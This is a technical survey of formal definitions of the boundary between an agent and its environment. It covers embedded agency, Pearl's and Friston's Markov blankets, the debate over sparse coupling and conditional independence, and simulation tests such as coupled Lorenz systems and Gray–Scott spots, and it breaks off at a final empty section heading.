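# Formal Definitions of the Boundary Between an Agent and Its Environment

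## Why an agent's boundary needs a definition

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve some goal. People, animals and robots are the usual examples. An agent's boundary separates it from its environment, which is the rest of the world. Skin or a metal casing is a good enough boundary for most purposes, but the laws of physics contain no such line. The atoms of a hand obey the same laws as the atoms of the glove around it, and most of the hand's atoms are replaced over the years.

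One practical reason to define an agent's boundary is that a rule forbidding a machine to cross a person's boundary is of little use until someone can say where that boundary is. Researchers in several fields have tried to define such boundaries mathematically. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers look for the boundary in the statistics of a system at a single moment, while the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch looks for it in how influence flows over time. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames divide up possibilities rather than space. Each approach splits the world into the agent's interior, an exterior containing everything else, and usually a boundary between them, which has parts of its own.

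### The agent as a box

In the standard model, an agent receives an observation and outputs an action at each time step. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, the agent also receives a number called the reward. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes the environment and the agent symmetrically, as a channel that predicts observations from actions and a channel that predicts actions from observations. Defining either channel requires first fixing the sets of possible actions and observations.

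*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Alexei, a video game player who is clearly separated from his environment, the game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the presses whose results he likes best. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is separated from its environment in the same way. It considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it reasons about.

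Their other character, Emmy, lives in the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her head. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so both she and the world can change how she thinks. She has no screen or controller, because whatever carries signals into her is also part of the world. There may also be a second copy of her. Demski and Garrabrant point out that where she draws the line around "herself" would then affect whether she thinks she controls one body or two.

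Engineers face a milder form of this problem whenever they set up a learning task. A driver's actions could be defined as moving the pedals and wheel, applying tyre torque to the road, twitching her muscles, or choosing where to go. The usual rule of thumb is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. This puts a robot's motors and sensors outside the agent, even though they are inside the robot's casing. The rule is sensible, but the modeller has to choose the task first, and the boundary then depends on that task.

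The choice of boundary has mathematical consequences. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a learning program whose input goes through a pre-processing step, which can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. The optimal value function (the best total reward obtainable after each action in each situation) will generally differ between the two descriptions. Suppose a filter strips the colour from a camera image of a single lamp, red or green with equal chance, and the program earns a point for stopping at red or going at green. If the filter belongs to the agent, the situation includes the colour, and the right action earns one point. If the filter belongs to the environment, the situation is a grey disc, and either action earns half a point on average, even though the machine is the same. Jiang notes that many algorithms run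 identically under both descriptions, but the assumptions behind many theorems about them can hold under one and fail under the other.

The boundary also depends on which agent is being considered. When there are several learners, each one's environment includes the others, so *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the boundary as specific to each agent. Software agents also have no physical casing to mark the boundary. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) considers a learner written as one long sequence of instructions, where it may be unclear which lines of code are the agent and which are its environment.

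In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Drawing on cases like these, they argue that each of the four conditions depends on a prior commitment whose choice is arbitrary. For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which counts as part of the person's equipment for sensing and acting in some activities but not in others. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical. On the boundary, it seems to me to move too quickly from showing that several lines are plausible to concluding that the choice between them is arbitrary.

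A stick is a reasonable candidate for inclusion in the agent while its owner is using it to feel their way in the dark, but a poor one when it is in a cupboard. The two cases differ in what influences what, and the formal definitions use facts of this kind to draw the boundary.

One can also start from the world and derive the box picture from it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Those eight cells are its boundary for one step. For two steps the boundary grows to the surrounding twenty-four, because the neighbours' next colours depend on cells further out. An agent in such a world is a pattern that carries out a computation, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal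 state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells coincide with the boundary of the internal cells for some number of steps, then the agent and the rest of the grid are related as in the box picture. However, every finite patch of the grid has a boundary in this sense, including a patch of blank cells that never change.

### Independence and shared information

A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability, such as the result of a coin toss. Two variables X and Y are independent if learning one changes nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if, for anyone who already knows Z, learning X changes nothing about Y:

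p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z), for all values x, y and z that can occur.

The underlying question, as *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) frames it, is when one piece of information is relevant to another, given what we already know. Suppose you toss a fair coin (X) and shout the result to a friend, who mishears one time in ten. She shouts what she heard (Z) to a third person, who mishears just as often, and Y is what the third person hears. X and Y agree 82% of the time, so they are far from independent. But anyone who already knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y.

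Conditional mutual information turns this yes-or-no condition into a quantity. It is the average information that X and Y still share once one knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) · log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) ]

The sum runs over all values, and the result is in bits. Without Z, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, I(X;Y). For the coin, I(X;Y) is about 0.32 bits and I(X;Y|Z) is zero. I(X;Y|Z) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z (Liu and Liu, 2018, *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*). A small positive value therefore means a small leak. In practice, one can only estimate the value from data, and the standard estimate cannot be negative either. When the true value is zero, sampling error can only raise the estimate, so a perfect boundary will tend to look slightly leaky.

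The coin and its two reports form a Markov chain, a series in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Most Markov chains in this literature run through time, with one variable for the state of the world at each step. The past and the future are conditionally independent given the present state. Several definitions of a boundary apply this idea to space instead of time, so that the interior and the exterior are conditionally independent given the state of the boundary.

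### Causes and interventions

Distinguishing a cause from a symptom requires a causal graph, because probabilities alone are not enough. Pearl explains in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* that the nodes of such a graph stand for variables, the arrows for causal influences, and conditional probabilities for the strength of each influence. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its children are the nodes its arrows point to. If no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph.

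Low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. Someone who sees the needle fall should therefore expect a storm, but not if they pushed it down by hand, because the push is an intervention that sets a variable from outside the model. To represent an intervention in a causal graph, one deletes the arrows into that variable and leaves the others alone. In *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) call causal relations essential for predicting how a system responds to interventions.

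Interventions raise Emmy's problem again in a sharper form. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If the agent knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the five, then the probability of taking the ten is zero, and the expected result of taking the ten is zero divided by zero. An intervention avoids the division by setting the choice directly and following the consequences. But somebody must first decide which node of the graph is the choice and disconnect it from its causes, which amounts to drawing a boundary.

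### Pearl's Markov blanket

Most of the statistical definitions derive from the Markov blanket, which comes from Judea Pearl's work in the 1980s on reasoning under uncertainty. A Markov blanket of a variable T is a set of other variables such that, given that set, T is independent of everything else in the model. The set of all other variables trivially qualifies, so the interesting blankets are small ones. Liu and Liu call a blanket "Markov boundary" if it is minimal, meaning that no variable can be removed from it, while Li and colleagues use "Markov blanket" for the minimal set.

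In a directed acyclic graph there is a recipe. The parents of T, its children and its children's other parents always form a blanket. Take a robot vacuum cleaner and six variables:

dust → sensor → motor → noise ← party next door, and noise → baby wakes

The motor's blanket consists of its parent, the sensor; its child, the noise; and the noise's other parent, the party. Dust and the baby are outside the blanket because dust affects the motor only through the sensor, and the motor affects the baby only through the noise.

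The party is the surprising member of the blanket, because the party and the motor do not influence each other. Suppose that, for any given sensor reading, the motor starts half the time, that the neighbours hold a party half the time, and that there is noise whenever at least one of the two is going. With the sensor reading fixed, motor and party are independent. If someone then hears noise, three equally likely cases remain (motor alone, party alone, both), so the motor is running with probability 2/3. That probability rises to 1 if there is no party and falls to 1/2 if there is one. Knowing the common effect makes its two causes dependent, and the information they share, given whether there is noise, rises from zero to about 0.19 bits. A node where two arrows meet in this way is a collider. Learning about something downstream of a collider has a similar effect, so a crying baby would also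 link the motor to the party. A blanket that includes the noise must therefore include the party.

A neighbour's party can belong to the Markov blanket of a vacuum cleaner's motor, though it is not part of the casing. The blanket is a set of variables that suffices to infer the motor's state, and its members depend on which variables the graph includes. If the model omits the sensor, the dust becomes part of the blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) distinguish "Pearl blankets", a tool of inference, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to mark the physical edge of a living thing. They argue that the second use needs philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

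### Joining systems

An agent has many parts, so its boundary has to enclose many variables at once. Liu and Liu prove that, under a condition that rules out certain cases of interchangeable information, pooling the blankets of the individual variables and removing the variables themselves gives a blanket for the whole set. Without that condition, the method can fail. If A, B and C are perfect copies of one coin toss, then A is independent of C given B, so B alone is a blanket for A. Likewise, A alone is a blanket for B. Pooling these blankets and removing A and B leaves the empty set, which is not a blanket for the pair because the pair depends on C.

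Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together, offers a language for such problems. A category consists of objects, arrows from one object to another, and a rule for composing arrows. If f is an arrow from A to B and g is an arrow from B to C, they combine into an arrow from A to C. The grouping of arrows in a longer chain makes no difference, and each object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing when combined with another arrow. For example, the objects could be kinds of signal, and the arrows could be devices that turn one kind into another. A thermometer turns temperature into voltage, and a switch turns voltage into on-or-off. Their composite is a thermostat, which turns temperature into on-or-off. Composition lets one work out the behaviour of a joined system from its parts and the way they connect. If a definition of boundaries has no such rule,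 someone has to examine the whole from scratch every time two bounded systems join.

### Five questions for any definition

The definitions come from different fields and rarely address one another directly. The same five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Does it separate inside from outside? The separation may concern prediction, as with Pearl's blanket, or physical influence, and the vacuum cleaner shows that the two can come apart.
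2. Can it follow an agent that moves? A fixed set of grid cells loses track of anything that walks away, and a living body replaces its material even when it sits still.
3. Does it exclude rocks? A rock has a surface, and Abel and colleagues observe that one can always credit it with a goal, such as rolling downhill. A definition that admits rocks may still be a good account of boundaries, but something else must then pick out the agents.
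4. Can bounded systems be combined? Cells make up bodies and people make up firms, and one would like to know when the parts' boundaries yield a boundary for the whole.
5. Can it be measured? A condition on the probabilities of every variable in the world may be exact and still be out of reach for anyone with a finite amount of data and no list of the right variables.

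## Markov blankets at a single moment

Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) applied Pearl's Markov blanket, originally defined on graphs, to physical systems that change over time. His standard example is a living cell. The inside of the cell and the fluid around it affect each other only through the cell's surface. Friston concluded that the surface is a Markov blanket between the two.

### Four kinds of state

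Friston splits the boundary in two. Sensory states are the part that the exterior influences and the interior does not, and active states are the part that the interior influences and the exterior does not. Together with the interior and the exterior, this gives four groups of variables:

| Group | In a cell | What its changes may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| External states | the surrounding fluid | external, sensory, active |
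| Sensory states | the membrane | external, sensory, active |
| Active states | the protein filaments beneath the membrane | sensory, active, internal |
| Internal states | the contents of the cell | sensory, active, internal |

The table describes sparse coupling, meaning the interior and the exterior never act on each other directly. It shows which parts act on which others and contains no probabilities.

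The blanket itself is a condition on probabilities. Friston considers systems that settle into a steady state, in which the chance of finding the system in any given configuration no longer changes. He also assumes that this chance equals the fraction of time the system spends in that configuration over a long period. (He has in mind processes lasting seconds to hours, which is wise, because over a long enough period every organism is dead.) The condition is then

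p(interior, exterior | boundary) = p(interior | boundary) · p(exterior | boundary)

with all three parts observed at the same moment. A boundary that satisfies it is a steady-state blanket.

In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) used this condition to define a "thing". On this account, something must have internal states that are statistically separable from the states outside it in order to exist. Things also nest, because the blankets of smaller things supply the states of larger ones.

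Friston expects blankets everywhere because many forces are short-range. If the influence between two parts of a system fades with distance, distant parts do not act on each other, and he argues that the parts between them must form a blanket. He calls blankets "(almost) inevitable" in such systems. He makes an exception for a candle flame, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

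The free energy principle builds on this partition, so it applies only to systems with a Markov blanket. Each state of the boundary has a corresponding most likely state of the interior and a probability distribution over states of the exterior. Pairing the two allows the interior state to be treated as if it encoded a belief about the exterior. According to the principle, any system with a blanket behaves as if it were updating such beliefs by Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Friston concluded in 2013 that lifelike behaviour is an almost inevitable result of having a blanket.

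### Where the argument works

Friston's step from sparse coupling to a blanket is valid for systems at thermal equilibrium. Equilibrium is a steady state in which the system passes from any configuration A to any configuration B as often as it passes from B to A. A film of such a system looks equally plausible played backwards. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, set out the derivation. Write x for the interior, b for the boundary and y for the exterior. At equilibrium the probability of a configuration depends only on its energy E:

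p(x, b, y) = exp(−β·E(x, b, y)) / Z

Here β is large when the temperature is low, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the interior and the exterior do not interact directly, no term of the energy contains both x and y, so the energy splits:

E(x, b, y) = E₁(x, b) + E₂(b, y)

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Once b has a fixed value, one factor therefore contains only x and the other only y:

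p(x, y | b) = [exp(−β·E₁(x, b)) / Z₁(b)] · [exp(−β·E₂(b, y)) / Z₂(b)] = p(x | b) · p(y | b)

Z₁(b) sums the first exponential over all values of x, and Z₂(b) sums the second over all values of y. The result is the blanket condition.

Three beads in a warm liquid make a simple example. A spring ties the middle bead, b, to a fixed post, and two more springs tie x and y to b. With each bead's position measured from its resting place, and with suitable units, the energy is

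E = b²/2 + (x − b)²/2 + (y − b)²/2

In the steady state, b has variance 1, and x and y each equal b plus independent noise with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.5 because both include b. Once b is known, only the independent noise remains, so the correlation is zero.

### Where it fails

Now remove the springs and let b influence x and y with a delay. At each time step b takes a fresh random value, while x and y each take the value that b had one step earlier, plus noise of their own:

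b(t) = noise

x(t) = b(t−1) + noise

y(t) = b(t−1) + noise

The noises are independent and each has a variance of 1. The variable b is like the brightness of a flickering lamp, and x and y are like the records of two people who each write it down a second late. The two people never communicate, so everything their records have in common comes from the lamp.

The correlation between x and y is again 0.5, exactly as with the beads. But this time the present value of b is fresh noise, with no connection to what either person has just written down. Learning it leaves the correlation at 0.5. The conditional mutual information is

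I(x; y | b) = −½ · ln(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.144 nats

or about 0.21 bits (a nat is the same measure with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits). Variables with a joint bell-curve distribution, as here, allow a second test. One inverts the table of their variances and covariances, and two variables are conditionally independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverted table is zero. For x and y the entry is 0 in the bead system and −1/3 in the lamp system.

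x and y are independent given the lamp's previous state, b(t−1), but a steady-state blanket may use only the present state. (Friston has since reformulated the blanket in terms of whole paths through time, which include the past.) How strongly x and y remain correlated given the present b depends on how much of its previous value b keeps. If each new value of b keeps 90% of the old one, with just enough fresh noise to hold its variance at 1, this correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.16. If b keeps 99%, it falls to 0.02. A boundary is therefore nearly a blanket if it changes slowly, but it can be a very poor one if it changes fast.

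The beads have a past too, and b's earlier positions influenced both x and y. They escape the problem because springs pull both ways. To see this, let b pull on x and y with strength 1, and let each of them pull back on b with strength g:

dx/dt = (b − x) + noise

dy/dt = (b − y) + noise

db/dt = −b + g·(x − b) + g·(y − b) + noise

With equally strong noise on all three, setting g = 1 reproduces the ordinary beads. Solving for the steady state shows that the correlation between x and y given b is 0.20 when g = 0 and −0.22 when g = 2, and that it is zero only when g = 1.

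The present position of b does not reveal all of b's past, and the unrevealed part influences both x and y, which makes them correlate positively. But b is also a collider, like the noise in the vacuum cleaner example, so knowing its value tends to make x and y correlate negatively. When action equals reaction, these two effects cancel exactly. Living things depend heavily on influences for which action does not equal reaction, such as light from a lamp, which changes what happens in an eye although the eye has no comparable effect on the lamp.

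### The dispute over sparse coupling

Advocates of the free energy principle have often equated sparse coupling with a Markov blanket. *The Markov blankets of life*, for instance, describes internal and external states as conditionally independent because they can influence each other only through active and sensory states. The lamp example shows that this restriction on influence does not guarantee conditional independence.

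Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed that Friston's 2013 equations express sparse coupling, while his later work uses conditional independence in the steady state. They also noticed that nobody had worked out how the two conditions relate, and they proved that neither implies the other. Their examples have four variables, one for each of Friston's groups, and every influence is proportional to the variable it comes from.

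In their system with sparse coupling, each variable decays at a rate of 1 and every influence that Friston's partition permits has a strength of −2/3. By their figures, the correlation between the interior and the exterior, given the boundary, is about 0.15. In another of their systems, the interior and the exterior act on each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but are exactly independent given the boundary. This second system is the greater concern for anyone hoping to use blankets for protection, because an observer who measured no leak would be wrong to conclude that nothing outside was acting directly on the interior.

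Biehl and colleagues also used a counterexample to disprove the 2013 version of the claim that internal states encode beliefs about external ones. Later versions assign the beliefs to the most likely internal state given the boundary, instead of the actual one. But that state depends only on the boundary, so it is unclear what the interior contributes. If the blanket condition holds, the interior cannot predict the exterior better than the boundary does.

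In their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr concede the main point, that sparse coupling does not generally produce a Markov blanket. They say that the principle applies only to systems that have both sparse coupling and a blanket, and that the early papers failed to make this explicit. Researchers still had to work out which systems have both.

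Their answer uses a standard way of splitting the average motion of a noisy system into two parts. One part moves the system towards more probable states and so counteracts the spreading effect of the noise. The other part carries it around among equally probable states, like a walker circling a hill at constant height. At equilibrium the circulating part is zero. For a system whose influences are simple multiples, the split leads to a short equation:

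J = (Q − Γ) · H

J is the matrix of direct influences of each variable on each other variable. Q describes the circulation, Γ is the strength of the noise, and H is the inverse covariance matrix, whose zeros mark conditional independence. If there is no circulation and each variable has its own independent noise, J and H have zeros in the same places, which is the equilibrium result again. With circulation, an entry of J can combine several entries of H, so the zeros need not match.

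Friston and colleagues therefore require that no circulation link the internal or active states to the external or sensory ones. They add two independence conditions, one between active and external states and one between sensory and internal states. They still allow circulation within each group. They suggest the eardrum vibrating with the air outside it as an example in the external and sensory group, and the nerve circuits that pace breathing as an example in the internal and active group.

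When there is just one sensory variable and one active variable, with equally strong noise, the equation shows that these conditions require their effects on each other to be exactly equal. This is the same balance of action and reaction as in the beads, but now within the boundary. Turning your eyes changes the image on your retina, and a change in the image can make you turn your eyes, but there is no biological reason for the two effects to be equally strong.

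The restriction is even tighter if there is no circulation between the four groups. Biehl and colleagues showed that the groups then form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states no longer act directly on internal states, and active states no longer act directly on external states, so it is doubtful that the names "sensory" and "active" still fit. Friston and colleagues treat the chain as a special case, but one that may be ubiquitous where forces are short-range.

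Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that can stay out of equilibrium. They found that the blanket and the required absence of circulation occur together only in "a very narrow space of parameters". Correlations spread around the loop of perception and action and link variables that don't directly influence each other. The systems that met both conditions generally lacked the sparse, asymmetric influences one would expect between an organism and its environment.

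Aguilera and colleagues compare the distinction to the one neuroscientists make between anatomical connectivity, which describes which brain regions have nerve fibres between them, and functional connectivity, which describes which regions' activity is correlated. Two regions can be strongly correlated even with no fibres between them.

Friston objected that such simple equations describe living systems poorly. The objection is reasonable as a point about realism, but it does not restore the general rule, and he offered no proof that more complicated influences would help. In *Knitting a Markov blanket*, Aguilera and colleagues later found leaks in simulations of two more complicated kinds of system.

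Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when sparse coupling does yield a blanket, for systems whose steady state is a bell curve. Take one external variable y and one internal variable x, with no direct effect of x on y. In the simplest case, where the circulation does not vary with the state of the system, they are conditionally independent exactly when

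Σ Q(y, i) · H(i, x) = 0

where i runs over all variables other than y. Each term multiplies the circulation between y and a third variable i by the dependence between i and x. The bead system makes this easy to check. By symmetry there is no circulation between x and y, so b supplies the only term, and that term is zero only when g = 1. Where the circulation does vary with the state of the system, Heins and Da Costa need further conditions. The main one is that the circulation between two variables should depend on those two variables only.

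They agree with Aguilera and colleagues that sparse coupling has no straightforward relationship to blankets, but they are more hopeful about large systems. If interactions are local, they argue, Q and H will both consist mostly of zeros. In a system with thousands of variables, almost every term of the sum will then have a zero in it, and the sum will probably vanish. They present this as an open question that depends on what real systems are like. (Heins is also a co-author of *Knitting a Markov blanket*, which calls the benefit of high dimension speculation.)

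The hopeful argument has two weaknesses. First, it relies on H being mostly zeros, which means that most pairs of variables are already conditionally independent, and whether sparse coupling produces such independence is the question in dispute. Second, locality concentrates the non-zero entries of Q(y, i) near y and those of H(i, x) near x. If x and y lie on opposite sides of a thin boundary, both sets of entries fall on the boundary, so the terms that could violate the blanket condition are the last to disappear. The argument is more convincing for a thick boundary, where variables near the outside have little to do with variables near the inside.

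It would also help to relax the definition, so that a boundary might count as good enough if the conditional mutual information across it is small, even if it isn't zero. Of the two lamps, only the slow one meets that standard, although both have the same arrows of influence. A claim about approximate blankets would therefore need to mention speeds and strengths, which the argument from short-range forces leaves out.

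### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

If a system does have a steady-state blanket, Bruineberg and colleagues would call it a Pearl blanket, but not yet a Friston blanket, which is the system's physical edge. Friston's followers often infer the second directly from the first. *Multiscale integration* describes a cell as having a Markov blanket and identifies that blanket as the plasmalemma, the cell's outer membrane. But the members of a blanket depend on which variables the modeller includes, as they did for the vacuum cleaner.

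In the lamp example, whether there is a blanket depends on that decision, even though the lamp and the two people do the same things in either case. If the variables are x, y and the present b, there is no blanket. If the modeller also includes the lamp's previous brightness in its present state, as one might if its image lingered on a screen, the two brightness values together form a perfect blanket.

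The best reply to the charge that Markov blankets exist only on paper is that something can depend on a choice of description and still be real. A train's speed depends on what one measures it against, but its speed relative to the track is still a fact. Similarly, once the variables are fixed, whether a system's interior and exterior are independent given its boundary is a fact about the system. A modeller can get that fact wrong and correct the mistake by measurement. This reply seems right, and it answers the charge, but it doesn't determine which variables to choose, and the step from a blanket to a membrane depends on that choice.

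Friston can also reply that he and his co-authors define a thing "stipulatively", as whatever has a blanket. If that is what they mean by the word, they are not confusing a model with an object, but "a cell is a thing" becomes a hypothesis to be tested by measuring conditional independence. Friston's 2013 argument relied on short-range forces to settle such questions without measurement, and the counterexamples have shown that they do not.

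Friston also accepts that there are many correct choices of variables. In his 2019 monograph he imagines zooming in from a solar system to a planet, a city full of commuters, one commuter's brain and the cells of that brain, with a Markov blanket at every level and no privileged scale. This view is consistent and fits the way scientists switch between levels of description. It is less helpful for finding where a particular commuter ends, because even if all these blankets exist, one must already have decided that the commuter, and not the brain cell or the city, is the agent of interest.

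## Simulations that tested for blankets

The counterexamples to Friston's rule came from linear systems, in which each variable affects the others in proportion to its value. Friston objected that such systems describe living things poorly. Researchers have since measured the conditional mutual information between interior and exterior in three nonlinear simulations, the last of which contains patterns that grow, divide and die.

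### Two coupled Lorenz systems

Edward Lorenz's three equations are a simplified model of convection in a fluid. They are also a standard example of chaos, because two copies that start almost identically soon behave quite differently. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, joined two such systems through the first variable of each. If the first system has variables b₁, x₁ and x₂, and the second has b₂, y₁ and y₂, the equations for the first are

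db₁/dt = 10·(x₁ − b₁) + 10·χ·(b₁ − b₂)

dx₁/dt = 32·b₁ − x₁ − b₁·x₂

dx₂/dt = b₁·x₁ − (8/3)·x₂

The second system has the same equations with the roles exchanged, and χ sets the strength of the coupling. The x's and y's never act on each other directly, so the coupling is sparse, with b₁ and b₂ as the boundary.

Friston and colleagues did find a blanket here, but in an approximation of the coupled systems. The approximation's steady state is a bell curve in all six variables, so they could use the same test as for the beads. The inverted table of covariances had zeros between the x's and the y's. They state that they make no claim about the original Lorenz equations.

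The Gaussian approximation misses a dependence in a single Lorenz system. The product b₁·x₁ pushes x₂ up, so x₂ depends on the other two variables. But the equations stay the same if b₁ and x₁ both switch sign, so over a long run any value of x₂ occurs as often with given values of b₁ and x₁ as with their negatives. This makes x₂ uncorrelated with both variables. Uncorrelated variables in a Gaussian distribution are independent, so x₂ is independent of the other two in the approximation.

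Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories of the original equations from random starting points and sorted the results into a histogram with 25 bins for each of the six variables. With χ = 0.5, the conditional mutual information between the x's and the y's, given b₁ and b₂, was not zero. Sparse data probably do not explain this result. The histogram has about 244 million cells, far more than there were trajectories, and such sparse data can create an appearance of dependence, but the same procedure gave a value near zero for two uncoupled systems.

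The two papers print χ with opposite signs. With the −0.5 of Friston and colleagues, the coupling pulls b₁ and b₂ together, and with +0.5 it pushes them apart, so the test may not have used quite the same system. The blanket probably fails with −0.5 too. Friston and colleagues point out that their two systems can move in step. If they do so exactly, the x's are copies of the y's and still depend on them when b₁ and b₂ are known.

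### Six spins

The second test in the same paper uses a version of the Ising model, which physicists first developed to describe magnets. Six "spins" each have the value +1 or −1. One spin updates at a time, and its new value depends on a weighted sum h of the spins that influence it:

h = Σ Jᵢⱼ·sⱼ

P(sᵢ = +1) = eʰ / (eʰ + e⁻ʰ)

Here Jᵢⱼ is the strength of spin j's influence on spin i. Interior and exterior spins do not directly influence each other. If the two spins in every pair influence each other equally strongly, the system settles into equilibrium, but otherwise it generally does not.

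Six spins have only 64 configurations, so Aguilera and colleagues could calculate every probability exactly. They did this for 10,000 sets of couplings at a range of temperatures, and compared the leak with entropy production, which measures distance from equilibrium. Entropy production is the average logarithm of how many times more often each change happens than its reverse, and it is zero at equilibrium.

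With equal couplings, the entropy production was zero and the blanket was exact. When the couplings were unequal, the leak tended to grow with the entropy production, most noticeably near the point where the spins switch between ordered and disordered behaviour. Some systems away from equilibrium do have exact blankets, but the tendency is still awkward for a theory of living things, because they stay away from equilibrium while alive.

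Both tests used only six variables, but defenders of the free energy principle expect blankets in large systems. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), replying to the earlier work on linear systems, argues that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large enough ones. It relies on a proof about a weaker kind of blanket, from Sakthivadivel's *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022). An exact blanket requires certain sums to be zero, whereas Sakthivadivel requires only that their total over all pairs of interior and exterior variables be small. The weak blanket also needs to cover only the variables one wishes to measure, on some timescale.

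Sakthivadivel reads the Lorenz and Ising results as evidence that weakened blankets exist, not as evidence against the concept. But he gives no threshold for "small", so it is hard to say what result would count against him. He also argues that two systems without a blanket between them would mix until their statistics were the same. The example of the two people watching the lamp is a problem for this argument. If one keeps noisier records than the other, their statistics differ, even though the lamp's present brightness still doesn't separate them.

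### Spots that divide

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested a much larger system. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals spreading across a surface. The first, u, is a kind of food that flows in at a steady rate. The second, v, turns u into more of itself and decays:

∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − u·v² + F·(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + u·v² − (F + k)·v

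The ∇² terms describe diffusion, F is the feed rate, and F + k is the rate at which v disappears. In 1993 Pearson showed that this model can produce spots of v that grow, stretch and split in two. When the spots are crowded, they compete for the chemical that feeds the reaction, and some of them disappear.

His grid has 1,024 × 1,024 points with two concentrations at each, or about two million variables, which influence each other only locally. Heins and Da Costa had called for checks in realistic models of locally interacting systems, and his model is fairly close to that. The preprint's sole author used the AI system Claude extensively for the code, the analyses and the text. He has published the code, so others can check the results.

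To locate the spots before measuring them, Pearson's program chooses a cut-off for v that separates them from the background, and marks the peaks of v above it. It then turns the picture upside down, so that each peak becomes the bottom of a bowl. The program simulates filling all the bowls with water at the same rate, and draws a border where water from two bowls meets. It then merges neighbouring regions that overlap when redrawn as circles, since they are probably one spot that the method has cut in two.

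A typical spot has a radius of about 21 grid points. The interior variable is the average of v in the spot's core, and the exterior variable is the average of v in a ring 24 points wide just outside it. Pearson uses the flux for the boundary, meaning the net amounts of u and v that diffuse across the spot's outline. One long run gave 96,315 measurements from 500 snapshots.

These averages discard most of the detail, but if they are dependent given the boundary variable, the full interior and exterior must be too, because summarising the two sides cannot add to the information they share. This reasoning doesn't extend to summarising the boundary. The two sides might be independent given a complete description of the outline, even if they are dependent given only two totals.

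The boundary should also change slowly, since a slow boundary comes closer to being a blanket. A spot typically moves about 3% of its radius in the time the chemical background takes to recover from a disturbance. But the flux changes about as slowly as the exterior, and only somewhat more slowly than the interior, so it is unclear whether the spots meet this condition.

The interior and exterior shared 0.075 nats of information without conditioning and 0.130 nats given the flux, so conditioning on the supposed blanket raised their dependence by 73%. As a check, Pearson shuffled the exterior values among spots with nearly the same flux, which removes any real dependence given the flux. The measured values were at least 21 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. A second way of finding the spots gave a similar rise, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. Local crowding did not explain the dependence.

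Pearson argues that the flux is a collider, meaning that both sides affect it. Chemicals diffuse from high concentration to low, so the flux depends on the difference between the two sides. Suppose that each side is either high or low, independently and with equal chance. If nothing flows, both sides must be at the same level, so seeing one reveals the other. If there is a flow, its direction alone shows both levels. Nothing flows half the time, so knowing the flux raises the information that the two sides share from zero to half a bit on average.

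The flux had looked like a partial blanket on a simple linear measure, because conditioning on it weakened the correlation between interior and exterior from −0.240 to −0.190. The collider may also account for some of this weakening, since fixing a difference makes its two terms rise and fall together, which would offset a negative correlation.

Pearson also conditioned on the concentrations of u and v at the outline, which lowered the dependence to 0.061 nats, a reduction of about a fifth. This result seems more informative for anyone who thinks of a boundary as a skin, because neighbouring points respond to the concentration at the edge, whereas the flux is a by-product of the concentrations on either side. He still kept the flux as his main boundary variable, to avoid switching to whichever variable gave the best-looking result.

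### How thick the boundary has to be

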